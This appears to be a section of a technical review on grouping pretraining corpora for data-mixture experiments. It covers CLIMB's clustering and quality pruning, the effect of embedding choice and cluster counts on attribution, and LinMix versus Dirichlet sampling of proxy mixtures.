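In *CLIMB*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2025) wanted groups of text that they could mix, rather than a list of topics, and they removed text they considered poor along the way. They started with Nemotron-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl that its developers at NVIDIA divide into 20 buckets by quality. *CLIMB* clustered only the highest-quality bucket, which contains about 500 billion tokens. The researchers computed embeddings with Stella, a 400-million-parameter model, and used k-means to form 1,000 clusters.

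To decide which clusters to keep, the researchers had a language model, Nemotron-340B, rate one million texts on writing quality, educational value, informativeness and freedom from advertising, with up to five points for each. Texts earned points for qualities such as correct spelling, coherent sentences and a professional style. The researchers then trained fast, simple classifiers to imitate the ratings and removed clusters that scored below 3. They describe this threshold as relatively loose, yet it left only 240 of the 1,000 clusters. Slides from the ASAP Seminar's *CLIMB talk* list low- and medium-quality clusters among those to drop.

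Diao and colleagues then merged clusters by the distance between their centres, using a threshold of 1.5, and obtained 16 larger clusters. This number depends on the threshold, and distances depend on the embedding model, so a researcher using a different model could not expect the same threshold to give a similar number of clusters.

CLIMB's main experiments use 21 groups, made up of 16 embedding clusters from Nemotron-CC and five existing datasets. The datasets are Cosmopedia (synthetic textbooks), FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages), Python-Edu (code) and two collections of academic data. The groups are therefore a mixture of embedding clusters and provenance labels. FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC both come from Common Crawl, so the same page could appear in FineWeb-Edu and in one of the clusters, and the two groups would then share the credit for it.

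Diao and colleagues named the groups only to help readers understand them. They gave GPT-4o a random sample of 100 documents from each group and asked for its four to seven main topics. Some descriptions are clear, such as "Python, Code". Others overlap or combine subjects with little in common:

| Group | Some of GPT-4o's topics |
|---|---|
| 5 | Vehicles, Ecology, Conservation Efforts |
| 8 | Biology, Genetics, Astronomy, Climate Science |
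| 9 | Earth Sciences, Space Science |
| 16 | Health, Minerals, Agriculture, Vaccination |
| 17 (academic data) | Role-Playing, Problem Solving, Mathematics |

The researchers say that the names help with interpretation but do not support definite conclusions. If a mixture with more of group 8 does well, that is evidence about the documents in group 8. Finding out whether genetics, astronomy or climate science was responsible would require another experiment.

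### Names, balance, reproducibility and cost

| | WebOrganizer | DataWeave | CLIMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 24 topics; 24 formats | 12 topics | 16 clusters and 5 existing datasets |
| Names | Written before labelling | Proposed for clusters, then merged | Added to finished groups |
| What sets the boundaries | Definitions, examples and a classifier | Embeddings, k-means and merged names | Embeddings, k-means, quality and distance thresholds |
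| What another team needs to reuse them | The classifier | The classifier, or the centres and names | The embedding model, centres and merging record |

WebOrganizer's names are the easiest to interpret because its definitions also include rules for placing borderline pages. Clusters, however, can capture distinctions that no one thought to define.

K-means tends to produce more evenly sized groups because it reduces total squared distance, which usually falls most when extra centres are placed where there are many documents. Wettig and colleagues tested this with 24 k-means clusters of their corpus and found them more evenly balanced than their own classes. The clusters followed topic more closely than format. Even sizes help with attribution because the regression has little evidence about small groups unless researchers deliberately give them more weight in some runs.

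Pruning and merging can make the groups uneven again. NVIDIA's *CLIMB* page describes a later release, ClimbLab, with 1.2 trillion tokens in 20 clusters. The first cluster has only 17.8 billion tokens, compared with an average of 60 billion.

Researchers can use WebOrganizer's published topic classifier to sort a new corpus into the same 24 classes, although its accuracy may differ on unfamiliar text. Wettig and colleagues also released their 200-billion-token corpus with topic, format and k-means labels, so others can compare the three partitions on the same documents.

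Clusters are also reusable if the centres are saved, since a new document can be assigned to the nearest centre. Running k-means again on a new crawl is riskier, because cluster 8 in one run need not resemble cluster 8 in another. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CLIMB* tutorial has options for the starting centres, the number of restarts, the random seed and when the algorithm stops. If the vectors do not fit in GPU memory, users can fit the centres on a sample and then assign all documents to them. If documents average 1,000 tokens, CLIMB's 500 billion tokens would yield 500 million vectors. At 1,024 four-byte numbers per vector, these would take up about two terabytes.

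Most of the computation goes into running language and embedding models. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, and roughly six for each token it is trained on. By this estimate, running one 140-million-parameter classifier over 200 billion tokens takes about a third as much computation as training a one-billion-parameter model on 29 billion tokens, the scale at which Wettig and colleagues tested mixtures. Labelling the same 200 billion tokens with the 405-billion-parameter model would take more than 900 times as much computation as that training run.

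K-means takes far less compute than embedding the documents. Stella needs about 800 billion operations to embed a 1,000-token document, while comparing the resulting vector with 1,000 centres takes a few million. Even a hundred rounds of k-means would add less than 0.1% to the compute used for embedding.

Diao and colleagues consider clustering simpler than WebOrganizer's approach and easy to scale. Clustering avoids the work of writing definitions, but their quality filter still needed a 340-billion-parameter model to rate one million texts. That takes roughly three and a half times as much computation as producing all the Llama labels for WebOrganizer's topics and formats, if the pages are of similar length and computation is estimated as the number of pages times the size of the model.

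### What one label per document leaves out

All three pipelines put each document in a single group, although many documents cover several subjects. WebOrganizer instructs the labelling model to choose the most prominent topic or format. A news article with a long comment section might therefore be labelled either News Article or Comment Section, and the label would leave out the other part. The graded label might record that the two formats were close, but a partition keeps only the top class.

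This can give credit to the wrong group. In the earlier example, a science document had an effect of 4 on the outcome and a cooking document had none. Suppose some pages are 60% cooking and 40% food chemistry, and their effect is proportional to their science content, so each page has an effect of 1.6. The classifier labels them as cooking. If they make up a quarter of the cooking group, cooking gets a coefficient of 0.4 even though the cooking text contributes nothing. The developer might then add more recipes and see no improvement.

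The WebOrganizer classifier reads at most 8,192 tokens, so a full-length book's label depends on only part of its text. An embedding model that reads the whole book still produces only one vector, so a book with chapters on medicine and law may end up between the medicine and law clusters.

One remedy is to label shorter passages. Guide Labs' *Atlas* divides documents into 44 million chunks, typically of 128 to 256 tokens, and gives them nearly 500 million tags, about 11 per chunk. A chunk can then count as both chemistry and cooking. But because the tags overlap, their shares add up to far more than one, and adding text about chemistry may also add text about cooking. A regression could separate the effects of tags that often occur together only if the experiments varied those tags independently. Of the 14 million distinct tags that Guide Labs generated, only about 1 million appeared more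 than 15 times, so the tags would also need merging before anyone could estimate their effects.

### Removing text before measuring its effect

A coefficient is an average over a group's documents, so pruning the group changes it. Suppose half the science documents are clear explanations with an effect of 6 and half are badly written pages with an effect of 2. The coefficient for science is 4. If a quality filter removes the badly written pages, the coefficient rises to 6. Each number is correct for its own set of documents, but a developer who used 6 to decide how much unfiltered science text to add would overestimate the benefit by half.

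Pruning can also change the apparent value of the groups it keeps. Coefficients are relative to the average, which rises when pruning removes weak groups. A group that was better than average in the full corpus may look worse than average among the remaining groups.

CLIMB removes whole clusters, so it discards good documents in low-scoring clusters and keeps poor ones in high-scoring clusters. The ratings favor polished, professional writing, so the filter probably removes more forum threads than textbooks. An experiment on the remaining 240 clusters cannot show whether the 760 that were removed would have helped with some task, such as understanding informal language.

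WebOrganizer's mixing experiments also used filtered text. Before drawing training mixtures, Wettig and colleagues reduced a pool of 1.6 trillion tokens to 200 billion with simple cleaning rules and deduplication. Deduplication changes the amount of repetition as well as the content, which matters when a group's effect comes from the model seeing the same facts several times.

Developers who want to measure the effect of quality can also split groups by quality, as the Olmo developers did with their quality tiers. Low-quality science text then forms its own groups, and developers can use proxy models to test whether it is useless or only less useful than the best pages. The drawback is that there are more groups, each with less text.

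## How does the embedding model shape the clusters?

K-means groups documents only by the distances between their vectors, and the embedding model sets those distances. Suppose a model describes each document by two numbers, the first depending on its topic and the second on its format:

| Document | Vector |
|---|---|
| Science tutorial | (0, 0) |
| Science forum thread | (0, 2) |
| Cooking tutorial | (10, 0) |
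| Cooking forum thread | (10, 2) |

If we divide the documents by topic, each lies 1 away from its cluster's centre, and the squared distances add up to 4. If we divide them by format, each lies 5 away and the total is 100. The best two clusters are therefore science and cooking. If another model makes the second number ten times larger, so that the threads lie at 20, dividing by topic gives a total of 400. Dividing by format still gives 100, so the best clusters are now tutorials and threads. Both models encode the topic and format of every document, and they differ only in how much distance they assign to each.

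The clusters also depend on where k-means starts. Suppose it starts from the two science documents, using the first model's embeddings. The cooking tutorial joins the science tutorial, and the cooking thread joins the science thread. The centres move to (5, 0) and (5, 2), no document switches, and the algorithm stops with format clusters, although their total squared distance is 25 times the lowest possible. Two of the six possible pairs of starting documents give this result. Developers reduce the risk by running k-means several times or choosing starting centres that are far apart.

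*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) proves that k-means leaves a grouping by topic mixture unchanged when every document lies close enough to its own centre, within a quarter of the smallest distance between two centres. The topic clusters in the example meet this condition. But the format clusters are also stable, so the theorem does not guarantee that k-means will find the topics.

### Measuring the overlap between partitions

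To find out what a set of clusters follows, researchers can compare it with a partition whose meaning they know. *Normalized mutual information* (NMI), the score that compared WebOrganizer's topics with its formats, depends on two quantities. The entropy H of a partition is the average number of bits needed to state which group a document belongs to, or −Σ p_g · log₂ p_g, where p_g is the fraction of documents in group g. The mutual information I is the number of bits saved in stating a document's group in one partition if its group in the other is already known. Then

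NMI(A; B) = 2 · I(A; B) / (H(A) + H(B))

In the earlier corpus, half the documents are about science and half about cooking. Science makes up 80% of source A and 20% of source B. Each partition has two equal groups, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. Once we know a document's source, stating its topic takes −0.8 · log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 · log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits. Knowing the source therefore saves 0.28 bits, so the NMI is 0.28 / 1 = 0.28. It would be 0 if both sources were half science, and 1 if all the science came from one source.

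Wettig and colleagues computed the NMI between their topics, their formats and 24 k-means clusters of the same 200-billion-token corpus. The embeddings came from gte-base, a model with 140 million parameters.

| Partitions compared | NMI |
|---|---|
| Clusters and topics | 0.46 |
| Clusters and formats | 0.13 |
| Topics and formats | 0.10 |

The clusters mostly reflect topic. A perfect copy of the topic partition would score 0.10 against formats, because some topics and formats tend to occur together, such as Software Development and Documentation. The clusters match topics only in part and still score 0.13, so they contain a little information about format beyond what topic supplies.

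In the two-source example, with two equal groups in each partition, an NMI of 0.46 corresponds to clusters that are 88% one topic, and an NMI of 0.13 to clusters that are 71% one format. Suppose again that helpful documents have an effect of 4 and the others have none. If topic determines which documents help, the clusters have coefficients of 3.5 and 0.5 and capture 57% of the variance in document effects. If format does, the coefficients are 2.8 and 1.2, and the clusters capture only 17%. The exact figures would differ with 24 groups, but a benefit from tutorials would still be spread across the clusters and could go largely undetected.

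Wettig and colleagues also tried 576 clusters and found NMI values within 0.03 of those for 24. The finer clusters are still more informative, because having more clusters raises the entropy in the denominator, so the mutual information must have grown to keep the ratio steady. Judging by the published class sizes, topics have an entropy of about 4.4 bits and formats about 3.9. If the clusters are roughly equal in size, 24 of them account for about 47% of the topic entropy and 14% of the format entropy, while 576 account for 66–75% and 17–27%. Smaller clusters therefore identify topics much better but still leave most differences in format unexplained.

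A developer who only wants a good mixture may not need to separate formats. When Wettig and colleagues chose mixtures for HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the format mixture raised tutorials from 3.6% of the text to 20.2%. A model trained on that mixture scored 60.6%, and one trained on a mixture of clusters scored 61.0%. However, a developer could not learn from the cluster weights that tutorials might be useful.

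Format can be recognized despite its weak trace. WebOrganizer's format classifier started from the same gte-base model and learned to recognize formats well, even without the web address. The trace is probably weak because of how embedding models are originally trained. Developers often train them for search, where a question should lie close to a page that answers it. The question and the page share a subject but usually not a format, so this training rewards a model for ignoring format.

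### Five embeddings compared on the Pile

In *Analyzing Similarity Metrics for Data Selection for Language Model Pretraining*, Sam, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2025) kept the corpus and clustering procedure the same and changed the embedding. They packed the Pile into sequences of 1,280 tokens and compared five ways of turning a sequence into a vector. Three used existing models: the general-purpose Universal Sentence Encoder; BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words; and Gecko, a newer model designed for search.

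The other two used a 200-million-parameter language model that the researchers trained on the Pile. "Output" embeddings average the activations in its final layer. "Token" embeddings average the fixed vector that the model stores for each token, so they ignore word order.

The researchers first tested whether sequences in the same cluster are similarly hard to predict. They recorded the loss on each sequence at several points during the training of a language model and calculated

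variance reduction = variance of the loss over all sequences / average variance within a cluster

Random clusters score 1, and a score of 2 means that the clusters account for half the variance. Both embeddings from the small language model scored much higher than those from the three existing models, at every stage of training and for every cluster size. Gecko did not improve on the older models. This test is only indirectly related to attribution, because two texts can be equally hard to predict but teach a model different things.

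Sam and colleagues also measured how well the clusters recovered the sources people had chosen for the Pile. The purity of a cluster is the share of its sequences that come from its most common source. Most embeddings produced fairly pure clusters. The small language model's embeddings again produced the purest, but Gecko's came third despite its poor result on loss, so an embedding can recover sources well without being good at grouping text of similar difficulty. High purity also doesn't show whether the clusters follow topic or format, since medical papers and code repositories differ in both.

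Finally, the researchers used each embedding to select varied training data. They grouped very similar sequences into clusters of about five on average and kept only the sequence nearest each cluster's centre. This left 200 billion tokens, about a fifth of the Pile's sequences. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on each selection, with three runs per method, and averaged the scores on 23 tasks. The last column below shows the gain without LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage.

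| Selection method | Average score | Gain over random selection | Gain without LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.92 | – | – |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 52.85 | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| BERT | 53.07 | 1.15 | 0.6 |
| Token embeddings | 53.13 | 1.21 | 0.8 |
| Gecko | 53.30 | 1.38 | 0.6 |
| Output embeddings | 53.83 | 1.91 | 1.4 |

Every embedding helped, and the best gave about twice the gain of the worst. Gecko's second place depends on LAMBADA, where it scored 40.1 and random selection scored 21.4. On the other 22 tasks, the three existing models were practically tied. Token embeddings did at least as well as these models, although they only encode which words a text uses. A measure of shared vocabulary that takes little compute may therefore be enough for removing redundant text.

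These clusters are far smaller than the groups in attribution experiments, which often contain billions of tokens. An embedding that is good at finding a text's closest neighbours can still separate 24 large groups poorly.

### Three representations for targeted training

In *Task-Adaptive Pretrained Language Models via Clustered Importance Sampling*, Grangier, Fan and colleagues (2025) also tested representations on larger clusters. Their method, CRISP, sorts web text into clusters, counts how many sample questions from a target test fall into each, and draws training text in the same proportions. If a cluster contains 1% of the web text but 10% of the questions, the model is trained on ten times as much text from that cluster as it would be if the web text were sampled in its original proportions.

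CRISP assumes that web text and test questions in the same cluster are interchangeable for training. Grangier and colleagues explain that a weaker condition is enough in practice: texts with similar embeddings should have similar loss gradients, meaning that training on them changes the model's parameters in similar directions. Attribution by cluster depends on much the same property.

The researchers compared three representations by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. LSI compresses word counts into 256 numbers. SBERT here means MiniLM, a small sentence-embedding model, and GTE means gte-small, a smaller relative of the model that Wettig and colleagues used. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of CRISP's cluster counts. ARC Challenge is harder than ARC Easy, and MMLU covers exam subjects from law to mathematics.

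| Clusters | Representation | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary web text | 58.4 | 27.4 | 30.0 |
| 64 | LSI | 65.0 | 31.8 | 31.1 |
| 64 | SBERT | 65.2 | 33.0 | 31.2 |
| 64 | GTE | 67.8 | 33.8 | 31.5 |
| 262,000 | LSI | 66.5 | 36.4 | 31.3 |
| 262,000 | SBERT | 71.2 | 38.6 | 33.4 |
| 262,000 | GTE | 69.3 | 37.6 | 33.4 |

With 64 clusters, most of the gain on ARC Easy comes from clustering itself, and even clusters built from word counts raise accuracy by 6.6 points. The representation matters more with 262,000 clusters, where SBERT beats LSI by 4.7 points on ARC Easy and 2.1 on MMLU.

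GTE leads with 64 clusters, while SBERT leads or ties with 262,000. This reversal may be due to chance. The ARC Easy test has about 1,190 questions, so each score has a standard error of around 1.3 points, and the ARC Challenge test is half as large. Still, the results don't support choosing an embedding model by its benchmark rank alone. GTE scores 44.9 and SBERT 41.9 on the clustering tasks of MTEB, a public benchmark for embedding models, yet GTE has no clear advantage with 262,000 clusters.

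Compute also influences the choice of embedding model. Grangier and colleagues estimate that embedding their 34.6 trillion tokens takes 5,400 GPU-hours with MiniLM, 13,300 with gte-small and 87,400 with gte-base. Gte-base has the highest MTEB clustering score of the six models they list, 47.9, but needs about 16 times as much compute as MiniLM.

### Other choices that move the boundaries

Changing the text before embedding it can also change the clusters. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes a system that clusters 1,891 machine learning papers to find recurring types of research idea. To keep the papers' subjects from dominating the clusters, the system embeds descriptions rewritten to leave out subject-specific details. With an OpenAI embedding model, the rewritten descriptions formed 31 clusters and the originals formed 35. SPECTER2, an embedding model for scientific papers, produced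 23 clusters from the same rewritten descriptions with the same settings. The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, sets the number of clusters itself and can leave documents unassigned, as it did with 48% of the papers in the 31-cluster result.

A similar rewriting step that removes the subject matter from web pages might make the clusters reflect format more, although rewriting a whole pretraining corpus would be expensive. An embedding model trained to recognize style or genre could also make the distances between pages depend more on format. Developers who already know which formats interest them can use a classifier instead, as Wettig and colleagues did.

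The clustering method also affects model accuracy. *GEM* (2026) compares four methods by the average accuracy of the resulting models. Ordinary k-means gave 38.5%, and a version that compares the directions of vectors gave 40.6%. A method that lets documents belong partly to several clusters reached 41.3%, and *GEM*'s own version, which also discourages very uneven clusters, reached 42.1%. The advantage of comparing directions may be smaller in studies such as those by Sam and colleagues and Grangier and colleagues, who scale all vectors to the same length before clustering, because the distance between two vectors then depends only on the angle between them.

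The embedding model matters less if it isn't used to assign texts to clusters. *RAILS* (2026) uses embeddings for retrieval and a language model for the clustering decisions. In tests on collections of a few thousand texts, changing the embedding model had almost no effect on the NMI with human labels, while changing the language model shifted it by several points. The clusters therefore still depend on an arbitrary choice, now mainly that of the language model, and the method takes too much compute for a pretraining corpus.

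Embedding models read a limited number of tokens, only 512 in the case of the original BERT, so developers must decide how to handle longer documents. If they cut off the rest, a web page may be grouped by its introduction or even its navigation menu. Grangier and colleagues split documents into windows of 1,024 tokens and embed each window separately. Their documents average about 1,440 tokens, so many produce two or more windows, which can fall into different clusters. Sam and colleagues' packing can combine several short documents in one sequence, whose vector then describes the mixture. In both cases the clusters contain pieces of text rather than documents, and a coefficient describes the effect of those pieces.

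### Does the same text receive the credit?

The main studies of clusters use different embedding models. Wettig and colleagues use gte-base, *Topic Over Source* uses BGE, and Diao and colleagues use Stella. *R&B* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses ModernBERT-embed to regroup small instruction and reasoning datasets. The studies also differ in their corpora, numbers of groups and tests, so comparing their results cannot isolate the effect of the embedding model.

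A brief search found no experiment that changes only the embedding model, or only the k-means random seed, and then checks whether the same text receives the credit. Diao and colleagues' main ablations vary the number of clusters, the size of the proxy model and the starting mixtures, but keep Stella as the embedding model. Ge and colleagues repeat their clustering experiments with three seeds and compare the loss of the trained models. Sam and colleagues change the embedding, as do Grangier and colleagues, but both groups judge it mainly by how well the resulting models perform.

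Two data mixtures can perform similarly but assign credit differently. Grangier and colleagues compared two ways of weighting the same 64 clusters, CRISP and the gradient-based DoGE. The model trained with CRISP weights scored 65.2% on ARC Easy and 31.2% on MMLU, while the one trained with DoGE weights scored 66.2% and 31.0%. The two methods favoured similar clusters but gave them different weights. If weights on identical clusters can differ without much effect on accuracy, two embedding models could also lead to equally good mixtures that credit different text.

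Researchers could test this directly by clustering one corpus with two embedding models, running a swarm of proxy models for each set of clusters, and estimating the coefficients. The clusters would not match one to one, so researchers would have to compare the results document by document. They would assign each document the coefficient of its cluster under each embedding, then correlate the two values across documents to measure how closely the two sets of credit agree. In the earlier corpus, where topic determined a document's effect, the same calculation for the topic and source partitions gives a correlation of 0.6.

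Some disagreement would appear even if the clusters were identical. When Wettig and colleagues searched for the best mixture with a standard procedure, the result changed with the random seed, and they had to modify the search to make it more stable. The experiment would therefore need repeated swarms and searches on one set of clusters, to measure how much the credit varies when the embedding model stays the same.

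## What changes when the number of groups changes?

Dividing a corpus more finely can reveal effects that larger groups average out, but not every split helps. In the earlier example with two sources, the source partition captured 36% of the variance in document effects. If a researcher also splits each source by topic, the four groups have coefficients of 4, 0, 4 and 0 and capture all of the variance. Splitting each source by the first letter of its documents instead, A–M and N–Z, also gives four groups, but they still capture only 36%.

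Splitting groups never lowers the captured variance, so this measure alone would favour as many groups as possible. The drawback is that researchers must estimate more effects from the same experiments. Suppose a researcher has 96 proxy runs and trains each on one group alone. Repeated runs on the same group give outcomes with a standard deviation of 0.1. Each coefficient is the average outcome of the group's runs, so its standard error depends on how many runs the group gets:

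| Groups | Runs per group | Standard error of each coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 0.014 |
| 24 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 96 | 1 | 0.1 |

With m groups, R runs and a noise variance of σ², each coefficient has a variance of σ²m/R. Baniecki and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, no other set of mixtures gives a smaller total error.

Finer groups remove a little noise if the documents in each group have similar effects, because it then matters less which of them a run draws. But in the two-source example this noise had a standard deviation of only about 0.002, so removing it would hardly help.

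### Small groups run out of text

Training a full-size model on one group alone is often unrealistic, because a small group doesn't have enough text. Developers who want to avoid repeating text therefore cap each group's share of the training run. If the corpus is six times as large as the training budget, a group's share of the run can be at most six times its share of the corpus. With equal groups, each can fill up to a quarter of the run if there are 24 groups, but only about 2% if there are 288.

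Adding or removing one of the 288 groups therefore changes the outcome about a twelfth as much, while the noise stays the same. For equal groups with a cap of c times their natural share, the results of Baniecki and colleagues imply that, even with the best mixtures, the variance of each coefficient is roughly

(σ² / R) · (1 + (m − 1)² / (c − 1))

With c = 6, the second factor is about 107 for 24 groups and 16,500 for 288, so estimating each coefficient equally well with 288 groups would take about 150 times as many runs. The larger errors matter less for choosing a mixture, since each small group also has less effect on the result, but they matter a great deal for working out which group deserves credit.

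With more groups, it is also more likely that one will look good by luck. If all groups were equally useful, the highest of 24 estimates would on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high, and the highest of 288 about 2.9. A developer who picks the top groups will therefore tend to overestimate them. Chen and colleagues found that the mixture with the best predicted score was not the best in practice, and that adding a penalty for moving away from the natural proportions gave better results. They attribute this to noise in the regression and differences between proxy and target models.

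### How many runs a swarm needs

Chen and colleagues divided a web corpus into 6, 12, 18 or 24 groups to find out how the number of runs should grow with the number of groups. Their regression has one coefficient per group and a constant, so with m groups it needs at least m + 1 runs for a unique solution. For each number of groups, they tried swarms of one to five times this minimum number of runs, with three random seeds. They then measured the gap between the proposed mixture's loss and the best loss they had found for that number of groups.

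Whatever the number of groups, m, the error depended almost entirely on the number of runs as a multiple of m + 1, and it was close to zero when that multiple was three or more. This is the basis for their advice to use at least 3(m + 1) runs, which means 75 runs for 24 groups and 867 for 288. Some earlier work had assumed that the number of runs would have to grow with the square of m.

A linear rule agrees with the first formula above, because the variance σ²m/R stays the same when R grows in proportion to m. Chen and colleagues did not cap the shares in their proxy runs and limited repetition only when choosing the final mixture. If the proxies must also respect caps, the second formula applies, and R must grow with the square of m to keep each coefficient equally precise. The figure of 867 is also an extrapolation to twelve times as many groups as they tested. They measured success by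 the quality of the mixture, so a swarm of this size might find a good mixture without reliably crediting individual groups.

The regression method also affects how many runs a researcher needs. With 24 topics, Chen and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted best with 25 runs, and their preferred log-linear model fitted best with 75 or more. Gradient-boosted decision trees, which several mixing methods use, still fitted poorly with 118. A comparison of coarse and fine groups with a fixed number of runs can therefore partly reflect how well the regression method works with few runs.

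Adding outcomes, by contrast, requires no extra training. Chen and colleagues tested each proxy model on 52 tasks and fitted a separate regression for each task. With 24 topics, this gives 1,248 group coefficients from the same swarm of proxy models. The separate regressions predicted results better than a single regression on the average score, and the resulting mixture also performed slightly better.

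### Leaving groups out of a run

A swarm's mixtures can be dense, with every group present in every run, or sparse, with some groups left out. Chen and colleagues found that sparse mixtures worked better for topics and dense mixtures worked better for sources, both for predicting results and for choosing the final mixture.

They suggest that this reflects how the groups were created. A topic partition covers everything in a web corpus, including topics that may contribute little, such as adult content, so the best mixture may omit some of them. Developers choose sources deliberately, so the best mixture probably uses them all. This explanation is plausible but untested. The topics and sources in these experiments also differ in number and size, which could affect the result.

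The centre of the sampled mixtures also matters. Swarms centred on the natural proportions led to an average loss of 0.765 bits per byte, compared with 0.763 for swarms centred on a mixture already known to be good and 0.797 for a poor centre. Researchers therefore don't need to know a good mixture in advance, but sampling around a poor one can waste the runs.

### Splitting groups during development

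The number of groups often changes while developers are building a model. If they split one of 24 topics into 15 smaller groups, they have 38 groups. Under the 3(m + 1) rule, starting again would take 117 proxy runs.

Chen and colleagues propose keeping the relative shares of the 23 unchanged topics fixed and treating those topics as one bundle. The new swarm then has to balance only 16 units (the 15 new groups and the bundle), which takes 51 runs. They tested this approach over five changes that ended with 64 groups. It achieved 95% of the improvement from recomputing everything and used 74% fewer proxy runs. Recomputing some of the unchanged groups too raised the improvement to 98%, with 67% fewer runs than recomputing everything.

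Reuse works less well when the old and new groups affect the same tasks. For example, adding programming tutorials might make some existing code less useful, but the code can't be removed from a frozen bundle on its own. Reuse also provides less information for attribution, because the new swarm estimates one effect for the whole bundle and none for the topics inside it.

### LinMix and the choice of proxy mixtures

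Researchers usually draw proxy mixtures from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generates random shares that sum to one. Its centre is typically a flattened version of the natural proportions. The mixtures resemble that centre more closely as the distribution's concentration increases, and at low concentrations a few groups dominate each mixture.

Baniecki and colleagues show that valid mixtures are hard to sample when there are many small groups with caps. Mixtures dominated by a few small groups exceed the caps, so the researchers must reject them. With 288 groups, the usual settings produced almost no valid mixtures. Raising the concentration from 0.1–10 to 40–4,000 made the mixtures valid but very similar to each other. Similar mixtures give similar results, which leaves little variation for the regression to fit.

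Their alternative, LinMix, makes the mixtures as different as the caps allow:

1. Put the groups in random order.
2. Fill each group to its cap, in that order, until the run is full. The last group may get only part of its cap.
3. Give the remaining groups nothing.
4. For the next run, use the same groups in reverse order.

For example, suppose there are four groups and each can have up to twice its natural share:

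| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural share | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Cap | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Run 1, in the order C, D, B, A | 0% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Run 2, in the order A, B, D, C | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Almost every group is at its cap or absent, so each pair of runs contrasts strongly. Baniecki and colleagues then fit the linear regression from the first section. To choose the final mixture, they fill the groups with the highest coefficients to their caps until the budget is used up. They prove that this way of sampling is the best possible on average for a linear model if all groups have the same cap. Real groups differ in size, and Baniecki and colleagues leave that case to future work.

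### From 24 to 288 groups

Baniecki and colleagues tested the method on WebOrganizer's 200-billion-token corpus. Their coarse partition uses the 24 topics. Their fine partition combines topics with formats, as in Health tutorials. This gives 576 possible pairs, and they kept the 288 largest, which cover 94% of the corpus.

For each sampling method, they trained 512 proxies with 30 million parameters for the 24 groups and 1,024 proxies with 60 million for the 288. They then tested how well regressions predicted the ranking of held-out runs. With 24 groups, linear and nonlinear regressions did well under both sampling methods. With 288, no regression on the Dirichlet runs achieved a rank correlation above 0.39. A linear regression on the LinMix runs did about as well as the best nonlinear one, and half of those runs were enough to predict the ranking better than the full set of Dirichlet runs.

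The Dirichlet mixtures produced only a fifth as much variation in HellaSwag loss, so noise hid more of the differences. With LinMix, a linear regression fitted to 30-million-parameter proxies also ranked proxies of 60 and 100 million parameters with correlations of at least 0.95, compared with at most 0.42 for the Dirichlet version.

The problem also occurred with only 40 groups, in an experiment that added mathematics and 15 programming languages to the topics and used tighter caps. LinMix's predictions had rank correlations of at least 0.94, while Dirichlet sampling reached at most 0.68 on three benchmarks. The difference affected full-size models with four billion parameters too. RegMix, an earlier method that uses Dirichlet sampling and decision trees, chose a mixture intended to improve mathematics. The model trained on it solved 13.5% of GSM8K problems, compared with 21.4% for natural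 proportions and 33.7% for LinMix's mixture.

The next table shows results for target models with about one billion parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens. ARC is the average accuracy on the easy and hard science questions. The last two columns give the loss (lower is better) on the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text.

| Method | ARC, 24 groups | ARC, 288 groups | HellaSwag, 24 groups | HellaSwag, 288 groups | Common Pile, 24 groups | Common Pile, 288 groups |
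|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 43.7% | 43.6% | 54.3% | 54.1% | 0.888 | 0.890 |
| RegMix | 49.6% | 44.9% | 56.3% | 54.7% | 0.842 | 0.878 |
| Olmix | 48.6% | 43.5% | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0.860 | 0.850 |
| LinMix | 51.0% | 51.1% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 0.847 | 0.834 |

With the finer groups, RegMix loses most of its advantage over natural proportions on ARC and is only 1.3 points ahead. LinMix gains 4.7 points on HellaSwag. Its ARC accuracy hardly changes, but its loss on the correct ARC answers falls from 0.785 to 0.757 bits per byte. The same increase in the number of groups can therefore help or hurt, depending on how researchers sample the mixtures and use the results.

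Baniecki and colleagues trained each target model only once, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The two models with natural proportions give a rough idea of the size of chance differences, since they used nearly the same data and differ by only 0.1 to 0.2 points in accuracy. A single pair can't establish the normal variation, but it makes chance an unlikely explanation for a gain of 4.7 points.

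### Why the finer groups helped

We can't attribute all of LinMix's gain to the larger number of groups, because the 288 groups also add information about format, which topics alone don't provide. If tutorials help with HellaSwag, the fine partition allows selecting tutorials, while the coarse one only allows selecting topics that contain many of them. A fairer test of the number of groups alone would compare 24 topics with 288 narrower topics. The fine partition also had twice as many proxies, each twice as large, and its swarm took about seven times as much compute.

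The rule for choosing the final mixture differs as well. LinMix's normal rule treats every additional token from a group as equally valuable. With 24 topics, this filled just four topics to their caps, so for HellaSwag the researchers used a logarithmic version that assumes diminishing returns and spreads the budget more widely. Their comparison shows how much this matters:

| Assumed value of more text from a group | HellaSwag, 24 groups | HellaSwag, 288 groups |
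|---|---|---|
| Constant | 54.3% | 61.5% |
| Diminishing (square root) | 56.5% | 61.1% |
| Diminishing (logarithm) | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Finer groups help under every rule, by 4.2 to 7.2 points. The constant rule does no better than natural proportions with 24 groups but is the best with 288. The caps may explain this, because the target model trains on about a sixth of the corpus without repetition, so the mixture determines which sixth it uses. With 24 groups, the constant rule takes all the text in a few topics, including both good and bad text. With 288 equal-sized groups, it would take about 50 groups, which could come from many topics and formats.

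The linear model and selection rule seem to have contributed more to the gain over earlier methods than the sampling method did, at least on HellaSwag. When Baniecki and colleagues applied their linear regression and selection rule to the Dirichlet runs with 288 groups, accuracy was 59.7%, compared with 54.7% for RegMix and 55.0% for Olmix, both with Dirichlet sampling. Replacing the Dirichlet mixtures with LinMix's own added another 1.8 points.

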